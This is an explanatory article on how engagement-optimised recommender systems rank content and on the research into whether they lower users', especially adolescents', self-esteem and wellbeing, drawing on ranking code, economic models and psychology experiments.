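# Unintended psychological harm from engagement-optimised recommender systems

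## How does an engagement-optimised recommender work?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as videos on TikTok, posts on Instagram, Facebook or X, and films on Netflix. Most social media companies train and tune theirs to raise engagement, meaning recordable behaviour such as watch time, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. For about a decade, researchers, regulators and parents have disputed whether this practice, called engagement optimisation, lowers users' self-esteem and wellbeing, especially in adolescence. Critics usually allege unintended harm, which, if it exists, would be a side effect of the software doing its job well.

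### From one swipe to the next

A fifteen-year-old opens a short-video app. She watches a dance clip to the end, swipes past a football clip after one second, then spends forty seconds watching a girl about her age describe a morning workout, and opens the comments. Although she hasn't searched for or rated anything, the app has recorded how long she watched each clip, the early swipe and the tap on the comments, and these records help determine which clips it shows her next.

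The service holds far more videos than any model could examine closely before the next clip has to start, so the software works in stages. It gathers a pool of candidates, predicts what the user would do with each, combines the predictions for each video into a single score and puts the highest-scoring video first. Then it records what the user does. Engineers use those records, along with everyone else's, to retrain the model that makes the predictions.

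Short-video companies publish little of their code. The best public view of how a recommender works comes from X, formerly Twitter, which has released parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You feed, the software collects about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts fit a model of the user's interests. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. A ranking model then estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post, and a last stage mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

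The 2026 version makes more predictions, about sixty per post according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the code that X released that August. They include whether the user will like the post, reply, send it to a friend, follow its author, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. Fifty posts remain after scoring, and 35 are shown. Because the model uses the user's latest actions as well as a longer-lived numerical profile, a feed can change within one sitting. If a user of a short-video app built the same way spent forty seconds on one workout clip, the model would predict longer watch times for other workout clips. The app would then show her more of them, without measuring whether the first had left her inspired or ashamed of her body.

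### The scoring formula

The step that turns many predictions into one number is simple arithmetic:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

An internal TikTok document that The New York Times obtained in 2021 gave a simplified formula of the same form, with terms for likes, comments, play time and whether the user plays the video at all. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that improve with a better model, from its weights, which are the company's judgement of how much each reaction is worth.

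In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply counted as much as a 27% chance of a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the reply to 5 and left the like and the repost unchanged. Suppose the model has to rank two posts for the same user. Post A is a provocative opinion that few people will like but some will argue with. Post B is a pretty holiday photo. The example below applies the real weights to invented probabilities.

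| | Post A (opinion) | Post B (photo) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of a repost | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a like | 5% | 40% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.575 | 0.385 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.235 | 0.300 |

Under the 2023 weights, the opinion scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.575 and ranks first. Lowering the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 puts the photo first, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The opinion ranks first only when the reply weight is above about 7.2, and the data can't determine whether the weight should be above or below that value.

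Facebook made the best-known change of this kind in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges among friends and family, over videos and articles from publishers, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal described internal documents that listed the points for each interaction: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Without the multipliers, and if every reply counts as a substantial comment, the opinion scores 1.30 and the photo 0.95. If Facebook had given a substantial comment 15 points instead, the photo would have led by 0.80 to 0.70. A company that weights comments heavily to encourage conversation also promotes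 posts that start quarrels, because quarrels produce comments too.

Weights can also be negative. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists X's August figures: minus 43.2 for a tap on "not interested", minus 58.8 for muting the author and minus 234 for a report, against plus 20 for copying a link to the post. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that the viewer will take that action, and the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. X added a comment to the code explaining this after readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report's weight can still decide a ranking. If the predicted chance of a report is one in a thousand for the opinion in the table, its August score drops from 0.235 to 0.001.

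X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. To stop one prolific account from filling the screen, it also reduces the score of an author's second post to 62.5% of its original value and the third to 43.75%, with reductions for further posts too. JOPR also describes a bonus for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If the viewer and the author of the opinion follow each other, the opinion returns to the top with a score of 0.835.

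Comparing two invented posts exaggerates the effect of a single weight, though. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 American election and compared the order under the old and new weights. The two orders were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. Most posts that score well on one kind of engagement presumably score well on the others. The weights matter most for posts that provoke many replies but few likes, or the reverse.

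Outsiders can seldom do this arithmetic. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release contained 30 ranking weights, all set to zero as placeholders, so readers could see which actions X predicted but not which it rewarded. Published weights also go out of date quickly. Twitter had already revised its weights file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the 2023 release.

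### How companies choose between versions

Companies usually choose between weights or models by running a randomised test, or A/B test. Software randomly assigns each user to the existing version or the new one, and analysts compare how the two groups behave. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the version.

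LinkedIn judged its latest feed ranker by engagement. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that, in tests against the old model, members spent 2.10% more time and produced 3.52% more likes, comments or reshares. The new ranker now serves most of the feed's traffic.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), published by Netflix, reports a much larger trial of 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood on the first day, while the other received every update that the engineers released. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which a member watched something by 0.21%. These systems improve by accumulating small gains like these. By Netflix's own estimates, a decade of progress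 in its algorithms raised the number of viewing days by about 4%, and two months of routine updates delivered about a twentieth of that.

Netflix tunes its recommender for plays and thumbs-up because it treats them as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for retention (whether members keep their subscriptions). Engagement is tied more closely to income at a company that depends on advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took about 98% of its 2023 revenue from advertisements. If it shows one advertisement for every few posts, then 2% more time in the feed means roughly 2% more advertising slots to sell. Every like or pause also supplies data for targeting advertisements.

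Engagement is also convenient to measure because the data arrive within hours, from every user, at almost no cost. A questionnaire about mood covers only the people who agree to fill it in, and a change in self-esteem might take months to appear. A new version that raised time spent by 2% and slightly lowered users' mood would therefore pass the usual test unless somebody had measured mood.

### What users get out of it

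An engagement-optimised recommender works only if its recommendations are useful to the people who receive them. Netflix offers about 7,000 titles in the United States, and social platforms hold millions of posts, far more than anyone could browse in an evening. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model of two million Netflix users' choices to estimate that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix replaced personalised recommendations with a list of the most popular titles, and by 16% if it picked titles at random.

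People who are recommended a title are far more likely to watch it than the average person who is not. The model by Zielnicki and colleagues attributes 51% of that gap to tastes the viewers already had, 42% to good targeting and only 7% to simply being shown the title. The recommender therefore leads people to watch things they would not have found themselves. Zielnicki and colleagues do not say how much better off this makes anyone, because their model measures viewing and not satisfaction. The trial by Aridor and colleagues suggests that this caution is sensible. Members with the updated recommender finished more titles and gave more thumbs-up overall, but gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of what they played.

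Filtering also helps users. X's code removes spam, malicious links and some violent or sexual material from recommendations, and applies stricter rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. Anyone proposing to replace engagement ranking needs to explain how they would filter posts.

### How researchers measure harm

Engagement logs do not record unhappiness, so researchers ask people about it. Wellbeing here means how people rate their own lives and feelings. In one common measure, people picture a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with the best possible life at the top, and say which rung they are on. Self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of their own worth. Researchers usually measure it with the Rosenberg scale, in which people agree or disagree with ten statements, such as "I feel that I have a number of good qualities". Many studies measure depression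 with the PHQ-9, which asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered the person in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 usually leads to further assessment, because the PHQ-9 is a screening test and a diagnosis requires a clinician.

Because these scales run over different ranges, researchers convert results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If ladder scores average 7 with an SD of 2, roughly two-thirds of people score between 5 and 9, and a change that raises the average to 7.2 has an effect of 0.1 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, a change nobody around them would notice. The same shift can still matter in a large population. If depression scores follow a bell curve and 6.7% of teenagers lie above some cut-off, raising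 everyone's score by 0.1 SD increases that share to 8.1%, or about 14,000 more teenagers in every million. Much of the debate over social media concerns effects of about this size, and people who agree on the size can still disagree about whether it is alarming.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The square of r gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so if hours on social media and depression scores correlate at r = 0.1, hours account for 1% of the variation in the scores. r does not show what causes the correlation. Heavy use might lower mood, low mood might lead to heavy use, or loneliness might produce both.

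A randomised experiment avoids that problem in the same way a product test does. Researchers might pay a random half of their volunteers to close their Facebook accounts for a month, then give everyone the same questionnaire. When researchers can't assign people at random, they can use a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides people in a similar way. Facebook opened to students at some American colleges before others, so researchers can compare students who had it with students who did not yet. This comparison works only if the order of the launches was unrelated to trends in the students' mental health.

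### Three separate claims

These methods test different claims, which people tend to conflate in public debate. An experiment that pays people to quit social media gives direct evidence about whether using it harms them. But people who quit give up the ranking, their friends' messages, the photographs and the late nights all at once, so even a clear result would not show whether engagement ranking itself is harmful. Testing whether the same users would have been better off on the same app with the items in a different order requires a study that changes only the ranking.

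Neither kind of study can establish that someone is to blame, because blame depends on what the designers could have foreseen, what else they could have built and what they owed their users. Social media could harm teenagers mainly by reducing their sleep, in which case a chronological feed of friends' posts might do as much damage as a ranked one. Ranking could also cause harm that no reasonable engineer would have predicted when ranked feeds first appeared. And a company could deserve blame for exposing its youngest users to a risk even if the average effect turned out to be close to zero.

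## Why would such a system harm people when nobody intends it to?

### When a proxy becomes a target

Companies can record what people do with a feed but not what they get out of it, so they use engagement as a proxy for value. This is often reasonable, since people mostly watch what they like. But a ranker shows only the highest-scoring items from a huge pool, and an item can score highly because it is valuable or because it is hard to stop looking at. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once somebody makes it a target.

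Suppose that engagement with a video is the sum of its value to the viewer and its pull, meaning everything else that keeps her watching, such as a cliffhanger or a shouting match. Suppose also that value and pull are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary equally. Among 1,000 videos, the most valuable would typically be 3.2 standard deviations (SD) above average in value. The most engaging would be only 2.3 SD above average in value, and pull would account for half of its lead in engagement. If pull varied three times as much as value, the most engaging video would be 1.0 SD above average in value, and pull would account for nine-tenths of its lead. Engagement and value therefore roughly agree for ordinary videos but differ most for the most engaging ones.

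The winner in this example is still better than a video picked at random. A ranker that rewards irrelevant qualities loses some of the benefit of choosing, but that alone makes nobody worse off than they would be without the ranker. It does harm only if pull itself is bad for the viewer, for instance because it keeps her watching after she would rather have stopped.

*Recommended Selves* (2026) describes that harm using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to want it. *Recommended Selves* argues that recommenders encourage this kind of conflict because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires.

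### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, with no interest in advertising revenue. The platform can still make users worse off because it measures their happiness by how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

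Each user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and whose preferences count as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to.
- *q*, or span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested in more.
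- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

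items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a visit to have positive net value. In the table, W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Feed | p | q | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
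| At the limit | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

As the feed becomes more moreish, time on the app rises by half and the value of a visit falls to zero. If the feed becomes even slightly more moreish than that, the user quits altogether, which would puzzle an engineer who had seen engagement only rise until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero net value.

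The feed in the last row, which holds the reflective self's interest for longer, also produces 14 items per visit, but it is worth seven times as much to the user as the very moreish feed. Engineers who looked only at the length of visits could not tell which of the two they had built, and both would pass an A/B test.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. If v rises from 1.5 towards 2.5 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the net value of a visit climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, where p is 0.68 and the user sees 12 items. After that, engagement keeps rising but net value falls, and when p reaches 0.93 she sees 24 items and again gains nothing. A company that starts with a dull feed could therefore spend years improving both engagement and welfare, then keep using the same method after it had begun to reduce welfare.

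Engagement can also be a poor guide to value when people aren't acting on impulse. A series of ten instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than one short video that answers their question, but gives them less value per minute. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the best content only by being more moreish or by holding interest for longer while offering less value per item.

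App features other than ranking also affect moreishness. Autoplay increases it by removing the moment when the user would have to choose. A menu of thumbnails restores that moment, but each thumbnail is another chance to hook the impulsive self. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, a screen of five will hook it 67% of the time and a screen of ten 89%.

The model shows that harm can occur without intent, but it does not estimate how common such harm is. It also leaves out habit and assumes that people know roughly how much they will get from a visit before they open the app.

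### Why recommending only worthy things fails

An obvious remedy would be to recommend whatever is best for people. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, explain why this tends to fail, with the help of a DVD. One of them joined Netflix in its postal days, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it four months later, unwatched. (The same person did eventually watch it, on a 15-hour flight.)

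Their model gives every item two scores for each user: enrichment, which is what she really gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options always include something outside the app. In the invented example below, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
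|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Short science video | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gossip clip | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling a rival app | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |

A recommender trained on choices will offer the gossip clip, which gives the user an enrichment of 3. If it offers only the documentary, she leaves for the rival app and gets 2. The best recommendation is the science video, which is just tempting enough to keep her from leaving for the rival app, but it has to appear alone because she would pick the gossip clip if both were offered.

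The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Suppose she is meant to be revising for an exam, and revision has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1. Its weighted average is 4.6, so she would choose any of the three videos over it if one were recommended, and it is best to recommend nothing. A company that sells advertising has little reason to build a recommender that does that.

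Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of these scores could maximise enrichment by choosing, in each round, the item that adds most to the user's expected enrichment. Real platforms lack that knowledge, so they also propose a way to estimate the scores from users' choices and ratings together. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, this method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation. They caution that the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to play, better than Instagram or X, where seeing a recommended post is almost the same as consuming it.

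### How much use is unwanted?

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the real-world equivalent of those unwanted items. They define addiction as habit formation, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed software on their Android phones to record their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

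To test for habit, the experimenters offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes a day less, as one would expect if using an app less for a while makes people want it less.

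To test for self-control problems, the experimenters randomly gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which most of them could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to use it, but their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% kept limits that constrained them through the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

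From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes they observed because they modelled long-run behaviour, in which extra use today also strengthens the habit and increases later use. They assumed that the time limits removed self-control problems completely, which probably makes the estimate too low, and that habits fade at a steady rate, which could bias it in either direction.

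The effect varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The payments for cutting back raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. This experiment therefore provides direct evidence mostly of lost time and attention.

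People can also overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users a total of about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The participants were adult volunteers with an average age of 34, and TikTok was not among the apps. More importantly for the case against engagement ranking, nobody changed how the feeds ranked posts, though other researchers have done so on Twitter.

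### Learning from its own effects

In both models above, a user's tastes are fixed and only need to be discovered. But engineers retrain a ranker on users' reactions to items that the ranker itself chose.

Suppose the fifteen-year-old with the short-video app would finish 60% of both workout clips and football clips. The app shows her ten of each, and by luck she finishes eight workout clips and five football clips. A ranker that always picks the kind it estimates she is more likely to finish now shows her only workouts. After a hundred more clips, its estimate for workouts has settled near the true 60%, but its estimate for football is stuck at 50% because it has shown her no more football. Her record now contains 110 workout clips and 10 football clips, which makes her look like a fitness enthusiast. Engineers can reduce the problem by showing some items at random, which slightly lowers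 engagement.

Algorithmic confounding occurs when a recommender is trained on behaviour that it has already shaped. In the model presented in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), this made users' choices more alike and left users with less value.

Tastes and opinions can change too. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a reader whose opinion moves towards what she reads. If she always follows the feed, her opinion settles somewhere between her original view and that of the recommended articles. If she minds that drift enough, she ends up worse off than if she had stopped clicking. She can do better than in either case by clicking in moderation to limit the drift.

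Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, connect such loops to Perdomo and colleagues' work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. Retraining a model on fresh data usually corrects its mistakes, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that when predictions influence behaviour, retraining can fail to settle on the outcome that is best for people. Habit makes such a failure more plausible on social media. If a feed gets someone to spend an extra hour on it today and she returns tomorrow out of habit, the new data will seem to confirm that she wanted the extra hour.

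The evidence for these loops is mostly theoretical. The models show how a feed could lead its designers to misjudge what people like, but the size of the error on TikTok or Instagram depends on how much random exploration those companies allow and how often users search for things themselves.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may also keep using an app they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this among more than 1,000 American college students in summer 2023. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

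The researchers first asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. To discourage bluffing, they explained that a computer would set the actual offer, and that she could receive it only if she had already said she would accept less. Asking for too much could only lose her the deal. They then asked how much she would need if they were also paying the other participating students at her university to deactivate their accounts. Finally, they asked whether she would want all the participating students, including her, to be off the platform for four weeks, and how much that would be worth to her.

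| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average student who uses TikTok would want $55 to quit on their own but would pay $24 for everyone to quit together. In the model that Bursztyn and colleagues use, the difference is the cost of being left out, which comes to $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. This student would be better off in a world without TikTok but worse off if she were the only one without it, so she keeps using it even if she is perfectly rational and has excellent self-control.

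Other answers fit this reading. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that fear of missing out was the most common main reason users gave for staying, named by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. Including students who did not use the platforms raised the average payment for a shutdown to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

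The exact amounts may be unreliable. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The shutdown also required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges involved. Participants in the Instagram study nevertheless put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

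A collective trap could form without engagement ranking, for example around a chronological feed that all of a user's friends used. The trap undermines engagement as evidence of value, because a trapped user may spend as many hours on the app as a contented one. An ordinary A/B test won't reveal the trap, since it assigns users individually and their friends remain on the platform whichever version they get. Bursztyn and colleagues add that companies can profit by making it more painful not to use their products. Their example is the green bubbles that iPhones show in conversations with Android users, which mark out people who don't own an iPhone.

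### Is engagement such a bad measure?

The best argument for engagement is that people can leave. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a feed that wastes people's time will eventually lose them. Some will leave early because they have better things to do. For the feed in the first table, the value of users' alternatives (W) was 1 for everyone. If W is instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 increases the number of items seen per visit from 10 to 14 among people who still use the app. But 43% of users leave, and total engagement falls by a fifth. A company that measured only the length of visits would mistake this for an improvement, and would need to count returning users to see the problem.

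*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people who use a service more often when its recommendations are good enough and gradually stop using it when they are not. In the model, interest also declines during long stretches of use, so a company that wants people to keep coming back has a reason to suggest a break.

Engagement can also rise because better matching benefits people. Aridor and colleagues present a model alongside their Netflix trial in which an improved recommender directs people from a popular default to the title that suits them best, so they watch more. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. However, some viewers in the Netflix model would rather do something else than watch even their best title,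 and they watch it only because the recommendation makes it more appealing. Whether they benefit depends on whether that added appeal reflects useful information or just a nudge.

Asking people what they want isn't fully reliable, because temptation can affect their answers too. If the user in the temptation example rated videos with equal weight on enrichment and temptation, the documentary, the science video and the gossip clip would all get 5.5. People also overstate their interest in worthy things, such as a copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* that they own but never watch. A company shouldn't simply minimise regret either. In the version of the two-selves model where moreish content is also more enjoyable, a feed with no unwanted items is worth 5 to the user, while the best feed is worth 9.7 and includes about two items per visit that she would rather have skipped. These problems are reasons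 to check engagement against surveys and to use surveys carefully in ranking, more than reasons to ignore what people say.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. A library of lectures might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with an endless supply of strangers' videos probably doesn't. Allcott and colleagues suggest a practical way to test individual features, by asking whether people choosing in advance would want them. A new feature that makes people plan to spend more time on the app is entertaining them, while the extra engagement is a bad sign if the feature makes them want to restrict their own future use.

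Retention is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because people leave only when a visit is worth less than the alternative. In the first table, a single user keeps returning while the value of her visits falls from 5 to 1. A collective trap makes her even less likely to leave, because the alternative is worth less when all her friends are online. At a moreishness of 0.85, she would quit if her evenings without the app were worth 1 per item, but she stays if her friends' absence lowers that to 0.8. Habit also delays departures. Participants in the 2020 experiment correctly predicted that cutting back would reduce their later use, yet before the payments began they adjusted their behaviour only 12% as much as they would have if they had fully accounted for habit. They also underestimated their future use of the apps by about 4%.

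The defence is weakest for the youngest users. It assumes that people know what they want on reflection and act on it, but Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them. A fourteen-year-old whose whole class is on the app can't easily leave it and may never have used a phone without it, so the company can infer very little from her daily use about whether the app is good for her.

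## How could a feed lower self-esteem or mood?

Allcott and colleagues estimated that people lose an average of 48 minutes a day to an app, but losing time need not make them think less of themselves. Psychologists have proposed four main ways a feed could lower self-esteem or mood. Users compare themselves with people who seem better off, watch how many likes their own posts get, and give up sleep and other activities, and some try to cut down and fail. All four could happen to some degree in a chronological feed of friends' posts, so the case against engagement ranking depends on what ranking adds to each.

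### Comparison and body image

In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure of how they are doing. In upward social comparison, the other person seems better looking, happier or more successful. The fifteen-year-old watching a morning workout might decide that she could look like that too (assimilation) or that she never will (contrast). Social media prompts many upward comparisons because people post their holidays and leave out the dull days. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, which pools 48 experiments with 7,679 participants, cites about three comparisons in 20 minutes on Facebook, against about one a day in ordinary life.

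The experiments mostly follow one pattern, which Fioravanti, Bocci Benucci and colleagues (2022) describe in *How the Exposure to Beauty Ideals on Social Networking Sites*, a review of 43 of them. Brown and Tiggemann, for example, showed 138 female undergraduates 15 pictures each on an iPad, with ten seconds for each picture. One group saw thin, attractive celebrities, another saw thin, attractive strangers of about their own age, and the third saw travel photographs. The students who saw celebrities or strangers were less satisfied with their bodies afterwards than those who saw travel photographs, and the celebrities had no more effect than the strangers.

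Across the 48 experiments in the meta-analysis, exposure to people who seemed better off lowered body image by 0.31 SD, self-esteem and mental health by 0.21 SD each, and wellbeing by 0.19 SD. A drop of 0.21 SD would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 42nd percentile. The overall effect shrinks from 0.24 to 0.18 SD after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. Volunteers who scrolled through their own accounts showed about the same effect as those who looked at pictures the researchers had picked, so the effect doesn't seem to require unusually glamorous photographs. But most of the experiments were very short, so they can't show whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over a year.

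The gap between the groups was 0.16 SD when the control group looked at people who seemed worse off, and 0.27 SD when it looked at neutral content. If comparison explained everything, seeing people who seemed worse off should have cheered the control group up and widened the gap. Perhaps looking at pictures of anybody makes people think about their own appearance, which most people don't enjoy.

Photo editing raises the standard further. In *What is beautiful is still good*, a beauty filter raised the rated attractiveness of faces by a median of one point on a seven-point scale, and the less attractive faces gained the most. About 90% of young women in a British survey said they filter or edit photos before posting them, according to *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 144 girls aged 14 to 18 to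 see either original Instagram selfies or versions with retouched skin and reshaped bodies. The edited selfies lowered the girls' body image, especially among those who often compared themselves with others. The girls preferred the edited versions, and they noticed the filters but not the reshaping.

Other research has found weaker effects or none. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* summarises two older meta-analyses of media images. Ferguson's covered more than 200 studies and found a correlation of only r = 0.07 between media images and women's body dissatisfaction, or 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied. Hausenblas and colleagues found that idealised images raised dissatisfaction by 0.34 standard deviations in people at risk of an eating disorder and made almost no difference in general samples. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (2021) found a very small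 association (about 0.08) between social media use and poorer body image in studies that followed people over time.

What people watch seems to matter more than how long they watch. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review that includes 22 experiments on TikTok content, reports that workout, posing and dieting clips generally lowered body satisfaction, while clips promoting body acceptance tended to raise it. One exception is an experiment described in *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, in which fitness clips worsened young women's mood but not their body dissatisfaction. In *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023) showed 226 people Instagram images for three minutes. Images of conventionally beautiful bodies increased body dissatisfaction, and images of more varied bodies reduced it.

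Cause and effect are harder to separate outside the laboratory. *“Looking up” linked to feeling down* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 54 samples and found that people who make more upward comparisons online have lower self-esteem (r = 0.26). This is equivalent to roughly 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the effect in the experiments. The difference may arise because years of comparing do more damage than a few minutes, but also because people who already think poorly of themselves compare more.

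Diary studies help a little, because they can compare each person's days with one another. Irmer and Schmiedek (2023), in *Associations between youth's daily social media use and well-being*, had 200 German children aged 10 to 14 answer questions every evening for two weeks. On days when children used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than they usually did, they were slightly less satisfied with themselves (a coefficient of −0.08, on a scale much like that of a correlation). They also had a stronger impression on those days that others were happier, prettier or more popular, and this impression accounted for a little over a third of the link. Sadness and happiness showed no clear link with that day's use.

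The same diaries also suggest that the feed may not be the only cause. In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, Irmer and Schmiedek (2026) found that some children's moods dropped more than others' on days when other people seemed better off. These children had worse moods overall, which in turn predicted a rise in depressive symptoms over the two weeks. Strong reactions to heavy social media days did not predict such a rise. The questions covered comparisons of any kind, including those prompted by a classmate rather than a video.

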